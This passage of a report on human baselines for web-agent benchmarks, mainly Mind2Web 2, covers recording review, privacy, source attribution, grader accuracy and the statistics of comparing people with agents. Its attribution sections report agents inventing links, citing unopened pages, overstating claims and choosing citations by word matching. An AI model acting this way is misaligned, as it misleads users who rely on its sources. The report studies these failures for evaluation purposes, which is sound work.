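The counting rule may explain much of the rest. Shen and colleagues don't define a human step. Their participants averaged one step every 3.0 seconds, while the OSWorld figures work out at one every 7.5 seconds, so either Shen's participants worked much faster or their steps were smaller. The figure of 15.0 human steps may also be a mistake. OSWorld's early agents were allowed at most 15 steps, and somebody may have later mistaken that limit for a human average.

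Abhyankar and colleagues show most clearly how much a counting rule can change the count, because they counted the same sequences in two ways. When they combined actions that a person could perform without looking at the screen again, the average count fell from 13.6 to 5.9 for LibreOffice Calc, but only from 9.6 to 8.8 for the email program Thunderbird. No single factor therefore converts one count into the other.

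Step counts are also a poor substitute for time. In *OS-Omni*, people took nearly twice as many steps on macOS as on Android (89 versus 46) but finished about 20% sooner. As in *ComponentBench*, one agent step can bundle several actions, such as clicking a cell, typing a formula and pressing Enter.

Researchers need to apply the same counting rule to recordings from both sets of tasks to tell whether a difference in action counts comes from harder tasks or from different rules. For web tasks, a sensible rule counts each click, each uninterrupted piece of typing in one field, each keyboard command, each continuous scroll and each address entered by hand. It excludes mouse movements and anything the page does by itself. If the team keeps the raw log, others can recount the actions under their own rule.

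### Reviewing the recordings

A reviewer mainly looks for outside help, work on another screen, breaks and misread tasks. Deciding how each of these affects the result is harder than spotting it.

| Problem | Signs in the recording | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Outside help | A chatbot or message window opens; a long passage appears at once | Exclude and replace the attempt; check the person's other attempts |
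| Second screen or phone | A long pause, then a fact that no recorded page contains | Ask the person; exclude if the missing work broke the rules or can't be reconstructed |
| Break | No activity for minutes, then work resumes at the same point | Keep; mark the break so that active time leaves it out |
| Misread task | The person looks for the wrong thing from the start | Keep as a failure; if others make the same mistake, check the wording |
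| Recorder fault | The video stops while the answer keeps changing | Keep the grade if other records look normal; leave out affected times and step counts |
| Site or system fault | Crash, outage or error page | Repeat the attempt and report the fault separately |

A session in which the person misread the task belongs in the baseline, though it is the most tempting kind to exclude because the person could clearly have done better. Misreading instructions is part of human performance, and agents get no second chance when they misread a task. The workers in *MolmoWeb* revised or repeated every session that failed review, which suits collecting demonstrations but not measuring a baseline.

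Shen and colleagues recommend leaving crashes, outages and grader errors out of comparisons between people and agents, and reporting them as faults of the benchmark. The same rule has to apply to both, so if a person gets a fresh attempt after a site goes down, the agent should too.

As with browser set-up mistakes, reviewers should decide which attempts to exclude before they know the grade, or they may be more forgiving of a long pause in a successful attempt than in a failed one. A second reviewer should judge doubtful cases independently. The team should publish the number of exclusions and the reason for each.

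#### How many sessions to check

A small random sample can easily miss a problem. Suppose that five of 90 attempts involved outside help. A reviewer who watches 18 of the 90 recordings, chosen at random, has a 32% chance of seeing none of the five. The reviewer would have to watch 40 recordings to get that chance below 5%.

Sampling by person works better if one person is responsible for most of the problems, as the evidence on AI use in paid surveys suggests. With nine people and ten attempts each, two recordings per person also add up to 18. If one person had help on every attempt, the reviewer would certainly see it. If that person had help on only half of them, the reviewer would have a 22% chance of missing it.

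For a study of this size, it is best to skim every recording. The 27.6 hours of attempts in the worked plan take about seven hours to watch at four times normal speed. The reviewer can then closely watch two attempts per person, along with any that look unusual in the logs, such as those with a gap of more than five minutes, a very fast success or an answer after few page visits. In a larger study, the reviewer can skip the skimming but should still check each person at least twice, including once near the end, when people may have become careless.

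### Consent, passwords and personal data

A screen recording can capture private information along with the task. It may show email notifications, sites the participant has visited that the address bar suggests, or their name in an open document. Universities and many other institutions require ethics review for research with human participants. The team should ask about this before recruiting, since a review board may want changes to how sessions are recorded. A company without a review board can still ask somebody outside the project to read the plan.

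The annotators in *OpenCUA* signed consent forms, which are especially important when a recorder runs on people's own computers. A good form lists every layer of the recording in plain words, including keystrokes, and explains who will see the files, when the team will delete them and how a person can withdraw. Permission to publish should be a separate choice, because someone may agree to let researchers watch a video but not to make it public. *Mind2Web 2* told completers that their videos might be published and asked them not to show sensitive information.

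A keystroke log can store a password in full, even when the video shows only dots. The network log may also contain the password, along with cookies that could let another person into the account without it. The keystroke logger should ignore password and payment fields, and a script should remove cookies and login data from the network log before anyone copies it.

Keeping real data out of the session is safer still. Zhang and colleagues gave agents the profile of an invented person, with an address, a CV and a fake payment card, and created a disposable email address for each run. Completers can use the same kind of profile. They will type a stranger's address more slowly than their own, but the agent has to look it up too. The prompts that generated many of the *MolmoWeb* tasks avoided the problem by ruling out logins, names, addresses and card details.

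Completers should also be able to pause the recorder and review the recording before submitting it, as *Work2Skill* allows. Its recorder captures only a selected part of the screen, which keeps out some notifications. But pausing and recording only part of the screen also make it easier to hide outside help. The better compromise is to turn off notifications, record the whole screen and log a reason for each pause.

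The team should label each file with a code such as P07 instead of the participant's name. *Mind2Web 2* asked the people completing tasks to put their names in their log file names, so anyone with access to the folder could see who had done which task and how long it took. The team should keep the list matching codes to people in a separate, encrypted place and delete it once payments and questions are settled.

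Times, step counts, reasons for stopping and a list of visited sites will answer most readers' questions about a baseline, so most readers don't need the videos. The team needs to check full URLs before releasing them, because they can contain search terms, email addresses or login codes. If the team publishes videos, someone has to watch each one in full first, because a private message may be visible for only a second.

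## Recording the source of each answer

Source attribution links each claim in an answer to the page that supports it. Search benchmarks require it of both people and agents because a correct answer may come from memory or a lucky guess. Gill and colleagues wrote tasks that need live information from the web, but still check each agent's list of visited pages in case the agent answered from memory.

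Links also let researchers grade answers that can't be written down in advance. One task in *Mind2Web 2* asks for IKEA furniture within a budget. Many combinations could qualify, and a stored answer would soon be wrong because prices change. With a link to each product, the grader can compare the price on the page with the price in the answer.

### The instructions for people and agents

| Subject | People in *Mind2Web 2* | Agents in *Mind2Web 2* |
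|---|---|---|
| What needs a link | Every piece of information or statement | Every claim and piece of information |
| Memory | Don't rely on prior knowledge; search to verify everything | Don't give critical information without actually searching |
| Format | Inline links or numbered citations, with full addresses | Relevant links in the answer |
| Practice | Two trial tasks with feedback | None |

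The sourcing requirements for humans and agents are similar enough that neither group has an obvious advantage. But OpenAI's Operator and Google's Gemini Deep Research sometimes omitted sources, so the researchers modified the agents' prompts. They told Operator to give each list item its own link that directly confirms it. They told Gemini that when a task asks for particular links, it must still cite sources for everything else.

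The changed prompts for two of the ten agents corrected mistakes that the feedback on the trial tasks probably also corrected in people, so the changes may look more like special treatment than they were. The other eight agents got neither changed prompts nor feedback. It would be simpler to write the most explicit prompt first and give it to everyone.

The instructions for people are also slightly ambiguous. They require a link for every statement, but elsewhere describe the "basic expectation" as links for all the critical points. This probably had little effect on the scores, because the grader mainly checks the information the task required.

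### How a missing link affects the score

The grader in *Mind2Web 2* divides each task into a rubric tree, in which large requirements branch into smaller ones. Each branch ends in a simple check that scores 0 or 1, such as whether a cited page confirms a price. The average tree has 34 of these checks, and the largest has 357.

Each part of the tree is either critical or non-critical. If a critical part fails, the larger part above it fails too, whereas a non-critical part can earn partial credit. For a part v made up of smaller parts, the score s(v) is:

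- 0, if any critical part scores below 1
- the average of the non-critical parts, if all critical parts score 1 and there is at least one non-critical part
- 1, if all the parts are critical and all score 1

Critical parts can therefore block credit but add nothing to the average. An attempt counts as a success only if the whole task scores 1.

A simplified rubric for the Pritzker task might have four non-critical parts (the winner, the winner's highest degree and two projects), each with two critical checks. A completer might get every fact right but forget the link for the degree.

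| Part | Fact is correct | Cited page supports it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Highest degree | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| First project | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Second project | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The answer scores (1 + 0 + 1 + 1)/4 = 0.75. The attempt fails even though everything in the answer is true. If the researchers make the winner critical, because the other parts depend on it, the same answer scores (0 + 1 + 1)/3 = 0.67. A missing link for the winner would then reduce the score for the whole task to 0.

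The rubric guidelines deliberately make the source check critical wherever a link can reasonably be expected. In the published script for the LLaVA commit task, the first check passes only if the answer has both a commit ID and at least one source link for it. The script skips all later checks after a failure, so an answer with the right ID, date and contributors but no source link for the ID should score 0.

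In the same script, labeling a check non-critical has an unexpected effect. For each contributor, the checks on the name are critical, and the check on the link to the person's GitHub profile is non-critical. A comment in the code calls the link "nice to have but not essential". But it is the only non-critical check for that contributor, so the whole score depends on it under the formula, and a correct name with a failed profile check earns nothing. This result is defensible because the task asks for the profile links, but anyone relying on the comment would expect partial credit. Testing a grader on invented answers that are perfect except for one missing link can reveal such effects before the grader is frozen.

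A strict rule on citing sources makes sense for users, who would otherwise have to search again to check the answer. But it also means that the success rate measures both finding the facts and remembering to cite them. Researchers can separate the two by saving the score for each fact and each link. They first need to stop the grader from skipping checks, as *Mind2Web 2* did when comparing the grader with a human evaluator.

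### Kinds of attribution error

The *Mind2Web 2* researchers sorted bad sources into these groups:

| Error | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid link | The address is malformed or invented, or the page has expired | Operator opened the right fellowship page but reported an address that differed by a few words |
| Missing link | No link supports the claim | Operator gave the birthplaces of Nobel Prize winners without sources |
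| Irrelevant page | The page opens but lacks the information | ChatGPT Search described game characters' abilities and cited a page that didn't cover them |
| Misread page | The page has the information, but the answer gets it wrong | A product page shows $220 and the answer says $230 |

Invalid links include invented addresses and links to real pages that have since disappeared. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tried to tell the two apart using the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. They classed a link as invented if it didn't work and the archive had never saved the page.

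Across ten systems, 5% to 18% of links didn't work, and 3% to 13% appeared to be invented. For OpenAI Deep Research, the figures were 10.1% and 3.5%, so about two-thirds of its broken links had once led to real pages. However, the archive is incomplete, and a real page it never saved would count as invented. The test is still useful for a human baseline, because a completer shouldn't fail over a page that disappeared after the attempt.

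### How people and agents compare

The researchers compared the 30 human answers they had checked for missing items with one answer per task from each of five agents. They found no invented links in the human answers. The most common human error was breaking a task condition, which OpenAI Deep Research did less often. People also miscopied facts. One person found the Pritzker winner Liu Jiakun on the prize's official website but wrote the name as "Lia".

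OpenAI Deep Research gave an invalid link or an unsupported answer on 23% of the tasks, and the other four agents did so on at least 50%. The paper calls this share the hallucination rate. With 30 tasks, 23% is about seven answers, and the 95% confidence interval is roughly 12% to 41%. The rate also includes misread pages, so "Lia" would count as a hallucination if an agent had written it. The clearest difference between people and agents is therefore in invented links, and comparing the agent's 23% with zero for people would be wrong.

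Those answers date from the spring of 2025. More recent studies suggest that working links have become the easy part. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested 14 models on research questions and checked whether each link worked, whether the page was on the right topic, and whether it supported the claim. These are four of the models:

| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the claim |
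|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

A reader who clicks a few links and sees pages on the right topic could easily trust these answers too much. Longer searches made the problem worse. When the limit on tool calls rose from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6.

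Onweller and colleagues scored each pair of claim and link separately, which is harsher than the scoring in *Mind2Web 2*, where a claim is accepted if at least one cited page supports it. If a sentence gives a hotel's price and address with a link for each, both links could fail because neither page confirms the whole sentence. Their software also applied a link at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, including some that the link may not have been meant to support. The true share of supported claims may therefore be higher than reported, but these rules can't easily explain the large differences between models.

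*LongSearchEval* (Liu, Li and Tan, 2026) tested newer models on 100 tasks, 46 of them from *Mind2Web 2*, and graded the answers using only the pages the agents cited. Each answer was divided into items, such as one hotel with its price and location. For the best model, GPT-6.1 Sol, an average of 68% of items were verified. An item could fail for breaking a condition of the task or for having a bad source, so the remaining 32% doesn't measure citation errors alone.

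None of these 2026 studies asked people to do the same tasks. Agents still make many source errors, but there is no equally recent figure for people.

### Saving the cited pages

Grading by link works only if the grader sees the page as it appeared to the person or agent who cited it. If an answer correctly gives a chair's price as $89 and the shop raises the price to $99 before grading, a grader that opens the live page would mark the answer wrong.

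*Mind2Web 2* saves the text and a screenshot of every cited page before grading. A script collects the links from all the answers to a task, opens each address in an automated browser and stores the result, including PDFs. The saved copies let others check or repeat the grading later.

The copy shows the page as it was when the script opened it, which may be hours or weeks after the answer. The script also appears to save each address only once per task. If a person and an agent cite the same product page on different days and the price changes in between, one copy can't show both prices. It is best to save a separate copy of the page for each answer, with the date and time, as soon as the answer is final.

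#### Blocked pages

The grader in *Mind2Web 2* treats a page it can't open as failing to support the claim. This is reasonable if the address is invented but unfair if the page is real and blocks automated visitors. Staff therefore replaced the saved copies of blocked pages by hand, using a tool that opened each page with a single click.

In one part of the study by Rao and colleagues, between 6.6% and 17% of the links, depending on the model, returned a 403 error, mostly from academic publishers. When the researchers tested such blocked pages with a real browser, 99.7% were live. Blocked pages would affect a task about scientific papers far more than one about recipes.

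Liu and colleagues labeled items "unverifiable" when all their links failed because of access problems such as blocks and timeouts. They reported one score that counted those items as failures and another that counted them as correct. These scores were 68.8 and 75.4 for GPT-6.1 Sol, and 38.5 and 50.2 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini's gap of almost 12 points is large enough to change how a model compares with people, so both scores are worth reporting if nobody can open the blocked pages by hand.

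#### Hidden and changing content

The saved copy of a page can lack the evidence that a person cited it for, even if the page loaded correctly. Some websites keep details such as delivery terms in a section that opens only when the visitor clicks on it, and the automated browser may save the page with that section closed. Evidence can also be cut from long pages. The grader in *Mind2Web 2* shortens text that is too long, and Onweller and colleagues kept only the first 5,000 characters for their relevance check, so a page whose useful passage came later could seem off topic.

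*Mind2Web 2* instructed the people checking its tasks to avoid any that depend on hidden sections or on unstable addresses such as search results. Excluding these tasks makes grading more reliable but also removes some of the clicking and filtering that people do better than agents. A team that keeps such tasks can have completers take a screenshot with the section open. The agent needs an equivalent, such as a screenshot from its own browser.

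Saved pages are also useful only with the matching task and grading script. In October 2025, after the human study, the researchers replaced fixed dates with relative ones in several *Mind2Web 2* tasks and released all the grading scripts. Anyone who regrades the original human answers must therefore check which version of each task the participants saw.

### How reliable is the automatic grader?

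The *Mind2Web 2* grader uses OpenAI's o4-mini language model to extract facts and links from answers and compare them with the saved pages. To test the grader, the researchers drew 15 tasks at random and chose two agent answers for each. An evaluator who knew the tasks but hadn't helped build the grader first reviewed the 15 rubrics and accepted them all, suggesting minor changes to two. The evaluator then repeated 720 of the grader's individual judgments by hand.

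The evaluator and the grader disagreed on 35 judgments. An experienced developer of the grading scripts reviewed these with the evaluator, and they concluded that 27 were the evaluator's mistakes. Of the other eight, three were wrong decisions by the language model, four came from information in collapsed page sections, and one came from two sources that gave different years. The researchers didn't count the last one as a grader error, which left seven errors in 720 judgments, or an accuracy of 99.03%.

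This is good evidence that the grader handles individual checks well, but the accuracy figure has several limits.

First, the developer re-examined only the disagreements, so nobody would have noticed a mistake that the evaluator and the grader both made. The evaluator was wrong on about 4% of the judgments. If those mistakes fell at random, they would have hidden less than one error by the grader. Shared mistakes are more likely if a confusing page misleads both. Re-examining a random sample of the agreements would have tested for shared mistakes.

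The re-examination also wasn't blind, and a developer of the scripts may have been more willing to find fault with the evaluator than with the grader. Before the re-examination, the evaluator and the grader agreed on 95.1% of the judgments. Liu and colleagues hid the automatic verdicts from their human reviewer, who agreed with their automatic grader on 94.5% of 946 items. On a subset of 172 items, two human reviewers agreed with each other on 93.0%. The items in that study were larger and combined several conditions, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that careful human reviewers achieve agreement of around 95%.

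A small error rate per judgment can also become a larger one per answer. The seven errors came from 30 answers, so they could have affected up to seven of them, or 23%. Because a single failed check makes an answer fail, the success rate could be less accurate than the individual judgments, which were 99% accurate. The actual effect is probably smaller, because an error doesn't change the result if the answer also fails for another reason.

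Finally, the sample contained no human answers. Completers could leave intermediate thoughts in their documents, and an automatic grader might mistake a rejected hotel for part of the final answer. A team that grades people automatically should review some human answers by hand, including every one that fails on a single check. It should review agents' answers in the same way, because otherwise the corrections will favour people.

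### Did the answer come from the cited page?

A link to a page that supports an answer doesn't prove that the person doing the task found the answer there. Someone who already knows the answer may write it down and then cite the first page that mentions it.

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) makes the same distinction for language models. It calls a citation correct if the page supports the claim, and faithful if the page also influenced the answer. For example, a model that already knows that Berlin is the capital of Germany might cite a page that says so without using it. It might even cite a page about Berlin's nightlife because it contains the word "Berlin". In their experiment, up to 57% of citations were unfaithful.

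Khan and Bhuyan (2026) tested this with small open models in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*. A model received five passages and correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, citing a passage about Ledger. The researchers then added four words from that answer to a plot summary of a Batman television episode and asked again. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary instead.

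On questions based on Wikipedia, about one citation in seven moved this way. Three agents trained with rewards for correct answers did no better overall than the original model. The test is a little harsh, since the altered passage contained words that seemed to answer the question. It also used models far smaller than current commercial ones, so the rate may not apply to commercial models. Still, it shows that a model can choose a citation by matching words, even when a better source is available.

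#### Checking the browsing log

A log of visited pages can usually show whether a human participant opened the source. The team first removes tracking codes from the addresses and accounts for redirects, so that two versions of the same address match. It then uses the screen recording to find when the claim appeared in the answer, and compares that time with the time of each visit.

| What the records show | Likely explanation | What to do |
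|---|---|---|
| The person opened the page, then wrote the claim | The claim came from the page | Accept it |
| The person wrote the claim, then opened the page | Prior knowledge, a guess or another source | Check the earlier pages and ask the person |
| The person never opened the page | A search preview, an AI summary or outside help | Watch that part of the recording |

The log needs full page addresses to identify the source of each answer. A record that someone spent four minutes on Wikipedia doesn't show which article they read. Visiting the right page doesn't prove that they read the relevant sentence, but a recording of them scrolling to it and then typing the fact is strong evidence that they did.

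Gill and colleagues use a similar check for agents. Their grader downloads the pages an agent visited and tests whether the information in the finished document could have come from them. For tasks that require citations, it also checks that the cited pages appear in the agent's browsing history. Agents that don't reveal which pages they opened can't be checked this way, even if they list sources at the end of an answer.

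Many agents would fail a strict requirement to open every page they cite. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) compared citations with browsing records for two models. OpenAI's Luna 5.6 opened 95 of the 496 pages it cited, or 19%, and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 34 of 1,458, or 2%. Luna worked mostly from search previews with a median length of 585 characters, so its citations to unopened pages were not necessarily invented. A preview may be enough to confirm a date, but it can leave out a condition that appears further down the page.

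Singha Roy and colleagues also found that agents often stated conclusions more strongly than their sources allowed. When they gave Luna the full text of its cited pages and told it to match its claims to the strength of the evidence, the share of materially overstated claims fell from 29% to 12%. Another language model judged which claims were overstated, and a human annotator who checked a sample agreed with only 62% of its flags, so the true shares may be lower. Overstatement matters less when the answer is a price or a name, but a benchmark that asks for conclusions from several pages can't rely on checking each link separately.

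#### When the page is wrong

A completer who carefully reads the relevant page will still give a wrong answer if the page is wrong. *Mind2Web 2* assumes that cited pages are accurate and doesn't assess their credibility. In the test of the grader, one answer gave the year as 2016 and cited two pages, one that gave 2016 and another that gave 2017. The answer passed under the benchmark's rule because one page supported it, whether or not that page had the correct year.

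For facts that don't change, researchers can check the link and compare the answer with a stored one, as the script for the LLaVA task does. For facts that change, they can require a first-hand source, such as a hotel's own website for its room rates. People and agents need to be told about this requirement before they start, because without it, citing a travel blog would follow the instructions.

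## Comparing people with agents

### The published scores

These are the scores for people and for OpenAI Deep Research, the best of the ten agents that *Mind2Web 2* tested between April and June 2025.

| Measure | People | OpenAI Deep Research | Agent's figure as a share of people's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 54% | 28% | 52% |
| Partial completion | 79% | 54% | 68% |
| Pass@3 | 83% | 40% | 48% |
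| Mean time per attempt | 18.4 minutes | 8.4 minutes | 46% |
| Tasks attempted | 30 | 120 | |

Partial completion is the average rubric score over all tasks. Pass@3 is the share of tasks solved in at least one of three attempts.

The abstract of *Mind2Web 2* reports that the agent reaches "50-70% of human performance while spending half the time". The range comes from two different measures, roughly 50% for success rate and 70% for partial completion, and is not a margin of error. In percentage points, the agent trails people by almost the same amount on both measures (26 and 25). It also fails about 1.6 times as often as people do, which is another fair way to describe the same results.

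Grok DeeperSearch fully completed 27% of the tasks and took only 5.7 minutes on average. A one-point difference between the two agents is smaller than the variation between runs of either one, so it matters little which agent ranked first.

### How precise is the 54%?

A 95% confidence interval is a range that allows for chance in the sample. If researchers repeated a study many times and calculated the range each time, about 95% of the ranges would contain the true value. For a success rate p from n independent attempts, the interval is approximately

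p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

With p = 0.54 and n = 90, this gives 54% plus or minus 10 points, or 44% to 64%.

The 90 attempts cover only 30 tasks, and three attempts at the same task tend to have similar results. If all three always had the same result, there would be only 30 independent results, and the interval would widen to plus or minus 18 points, or 36% to 72%.

The real uncertainty lies between these two extremes. If ρ is the correlation between two attempts at the same task, the interval for three attempts per task is

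p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)(1 + 2ρ)/90).

The margin is 10 points if ρ is 0 and 18 points if ρ is 1. The human Pass@3 score suggests that ρ is about 0.2, as explained below, which gives a margin of about 12 points either way, or a human score between 42% and 66%. The agent's score of 28% is then between 42% and 67% of the human score. This range is wider than the published one, even though it includes only the uncertainty about the human score.

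Even a margin of 12 points either way may be too narrow, because only seven people took part. If the success rates of similar people have a standard deviation of 10 points (an assumption), accounting for differences between people widens the margin to about 14 points.

The results table in *Mind2Web 2* gives the human success rate as 0.54 ± 0.07. The 0.07 is a standard deviation, apparently across the three rounds of attempts, though readers could easily mistake it for a confidence interval. It measures how much the result changed when different people attempted the same 30 tasks, not how much it would change with 30 other tasks.

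### Putting people and agents on the same tasks

The people's 30 tasks are a random subset of the agents' 120, but they could by chance be easier or harder than the full set. Judging from how much the agent's results vary between tasks, OpenAI Deep Research, which scored 28% overall, would score between about 16% and 40% on 95% of such subsets. A score of 16% on the people's tasks would be only 30% of the human success rate, while a score of 40% would be 74% of it.

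Fixing this should take almost no extra work. Every agent ran three times on all 120 tasks, so the researchers already have 90 scores for each agent on the 30 tasks that people attempted. They would only need to publish these beside the human scores, preferably task by task.

Suppose the matched scores turned out to be 49 successes in 90 attempts for people and 25 in 90 for the agent. For each task, subtract the agent's number of successes from the people's. These invented results show how the differences might look:

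| People's successes minus the agent's | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 | +3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | 1 | 2 | 9 | 10 | 6 | 2 |

The differences add up to 24 successes, so people lead by 24/90, or 27 percentage points. To find the confidence interval, express each task's difference as a share of three attempts. The standard deviation of the 30 differences is then 39 points, and the interval is

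27 ± 2.05 × 39/√30,

or roughly 12 to 41 points. (The multiplier is 2.05 rather than 1.96 because the sample is small.) Treating the same scores as two unrelated samples would give about 19 points either way instead of 14. Pairing helps because tasks that are hard for people are often hard for the agent too, and subtraction removes the difficulty they share.

A task-by-task comparison also shows where the agent does better. In one *Mind2Web 2* task that asked for news articles meeting detailed conditions, every human participant overlooked something and failed, while most agents did better. A firm with many such tasks would learn more from that result than from the average.

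#### The current leaderboard

The official leaderboard, on OSU NLP Group's *Mind2Web 2 Overview*, ranks agents on the 120 test tasks using the same measures as the paper, so comparing a new entry with the 54% repeats the mismatch.

Newer scores have two further problems. Because of the task changes in October 2025, an agent tested since then may have attempted a different version of a task from the one people saw. The researchers originally kept the test set's grading scripts private to make it harder for developers to train agents against the grader. A higher score since the scripts' release could partly reflect such training, although the release alone doesn't show that any developer has done it.

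The agent scores from spring 2025 are a poor guide to current systems. GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra tops Steel's rankings for BrowseComp, OpenAI's benchmark of hard search questions, with 92.2%. That score comes from different tasks, so it can't replace the 28%, but it suggests that the 28% is badly out of date as a measure of today's agents.

### What Pass@3 compares

Pass@3 counts a task as solved if any of three attempts is correct. The human attempts come from three different people, while an agent's come from running the same system three times. The human score of 83% (25 of 30 tasks) therefore describes a team of three that always picks a correct answer when one of its members has found it. It would be wrong to present that score as what one person can do.

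If the three attempts were independent and every task had the same chance of success p, at least one would succeed with probability

1 − (1 − p)³.

That gives 90% for people and 63% for OpenAI Deep Research. If every attempt at a given task had the same result, a second or third try would never help, and Pass@3 would equal the success rate.

| | If attempts always agree | Observed | If attempts are independent |
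|---|---|---|---|
| People | 54% | 83% | 90% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 28% | 40% | 63% |

Both observed scores are lower than independence would give, and differences in task difficulty can explain this. Suppose people have a 77% chance of success on half of the tasks and a 31% chance on the other half, for an average of 54%. All three people then fail on about 1% of the easier tasks and 33% of the harder ones. That averages to 17% of all tasks, which gives the observed Pass@3 of 83%. Extra attempts add little on the easier tasks, where one is usually enough, and often fail on the harder ones.

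The agent's chance of success must vary much more between tasks than people's does, with its successes concentrated on fewer tasks. For example, its scores would fit no chance of success on 58% of the tasks and a 67% chance on the rest, though many other divisions would fit too. This concentration is plausible because each run uses the same model and tools and may meet the same blocked website, while people's failures look more like slips that another person might not make. However, the two sets of tasks differ, which could explain part of the contrast.

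A broken task or a faulty grader can cause all three attempts to fail, just as a very hard task can. Researchers should therefore examine the five tasks that no person solved before calling them difficult.

Differences in skill between the three people have the opposite effect, giving the group a slightly higher Pass@3 than a uniform group with the same average. If their chances on a task are 80%, 54% and 28%, all three fail 6.6% of the time, compared with 9.7% if each has a 54% chance. Repeated runs of one agent get no such benefit. Pooling one run from each of three different agents would be a closer match. Asking one person to try the same task three times wouldn't work, because the person would remember the first attempt.

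Pass@3 can also distinguish agents that have the same success rate. Grok DeepSearch and Gemini Deep Research both fully completed 18% of the tasks, but Grok's Pass@3 score was 36% and Gemini's was 30%. Grok's successes were spread over more tasks, so running it again helps more, but only if the user can recognise a correct answer. Otherwise, the ordinary success rate is the better guide.

### Minutes per success

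The claim that the agent took half the time is based on average time per attempt, including failed attempts. Dividing the average time by the success rate gives the time spent per fully correct answer.

| | Minutes per attempt | Success rate | Minutes per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.4 | 54% | 34 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 8.4 | 28% | 30 |
| Grok DeeperSearch | 5.7 | 27% | 21 |
| Gemini Deep Research | 7.4 | 18% | 41 |
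| OpenAI Operator | 9.7 | 10% | 97 |
| ChatGPT Search | under 1 | 6% | under 17 |

On this measure, OpenAI Deep Research saves about 12% of the time instead of 54%. Even that saving is uncertain, because a human success rate between 42% and 66% gives 28 to 44 minutes per success, and the agent's 30 minutes falls within that range. Grok DeeperSearch still looks faster than people after the correction.

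Akkil, Allaham and colleagues (2026) found in *Emergence WebVoyager* that Operator tended to take longer on tasks it failed than on those it completed. Reporting only the times of successful runs would therefore understate how long the agent takes on average.

Minutes per success can also mislead by making an unreliable system look efficient. In the last row of the table, ChatGPT Search appears twice as efficient as people, although 94% of its answers fail. That would help a user only if someone could identify the 6% that succeed without extra time or effort.

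#### Adding the time to check answers

If checking an answer takes c minutes, the time per verified success is (t + c)/p, where t is the time per attempt and p is the success rate. Including the time to read each answer once reverses the order of people and OpenAI Deep Research, putting people ahead. The agent's answers average 559 words and people's average 186, which take about 2.3 and 0.8 minutes to read at 240 words a minute. The time per verified success is then 38 minutes for the agent and 36 for people. If checking takes ten minutes per answer, it is 66 minutes for the agent, 53 for people and around three hours for ChatGPT Search.

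These totals weight agent and human minutes equally, but an employer may count only the human labour. If a person spends ten minutes checking each of the agent's answers, one success takes 36 minutes of human work, compared with 53 when people also do the searching. The agent saves labour as long as checking takes less than about 20 minutes per answer.

Dong and colleagues recommend reporting the cost in dollars per attempt and per verified success, including the model, tools, computing environment and verification. At $25 an hour and ten minutes per check, a verified success costs about $22 with people and $15 with the agent, excluding the cost of running the agent. The agent would be cheaper overall if each run cost less than about $2.

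All of these figures assume that a failed task can be retried with the same chance of success. The Pass@3 scores show that this is wrong for OpenAI Deep Research, which failed 60% of its tasks in all three runs. Its 30 minutes per success is an average over the whole benchmark, so a user who needs the answer to one particular task may wait much longer or never get it.

### When people and agents have different graders

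In their July 2026 audit of 150 recorded failures, Dong and colleagues found that the automatic grader had wrongly failed 10.7% of the runs (95% confidence interval 6.7% to 16.6%) and that broken tasks had caused wrong verdicts in another 4.7% (2.3% to 9.3%).

Errors of this size can make people appear to outperform an agent that does equally well. Suppose that people and an agent each complete 50 of 100 tasks, and that researchers grade the people by hand and the agent with a script. If 10.7% of the failures the script records are actually successes, it passes only 44 of the agent's runs. About 2.6 of the 56 recorded failures would come from broken tasks. If the hand graders notice these tasks and drop them for people only, the human score rises to 50/97.4, or 51%. The published comparison would then be 51% to 44%.

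The bias can be considerably larger. In *AgentRewardBench*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) had six experts review 1,302 agent runs from five web benchmarks. The experts agreed with 83.8% of the passes given by the benchmarks' own scripts (the precision), but the scripts passed only 55.9% of the runs that the experts considered successful (the recall). The scripts therefore counted about two-thirds as many successes as the experts did (recall divided by precision). At that ratio, an agent that succeeded half of the time would score about 33%.

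The two studies' figures, 10.7% and 44.1%, are more consistent than they look. The samples overlap, since 93 of the 150 audited runs came from *AgentRewardBench*, and the percentages have different denominators. If agents succeed on only a fifth of the tasks and a script misses 44% of those successes, about 10% of the runs it rejects are actually successes. If agents succeeded on half the tasks, that share would be about a third. The 10.7% therefore can't be assumed to hold for people or stronger agents.

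Scoring people and agents with the same script is fairer, but it can still distort the gap between them. If the script counts only two-thirds of the real successes in each group, true success rates of 60% for people and 30% for an agent become 40% and 20%. The human lead shrinks from 30 percentage points to 20, although the ratio stays the same.

#### Language models as graders

Graders based on language models can instead be too generous. In the study by Lù and colleagues, one judge using GPT-4o had a precision of 69.8% and a recall of 83.1%, so it counted about 19% more successes than the experts did. At that ratio, a true success rate of 50% would be measured as about 60%, giving the agent an advantage of about ten percentage points if this judge graded the agent and experts graded the people.

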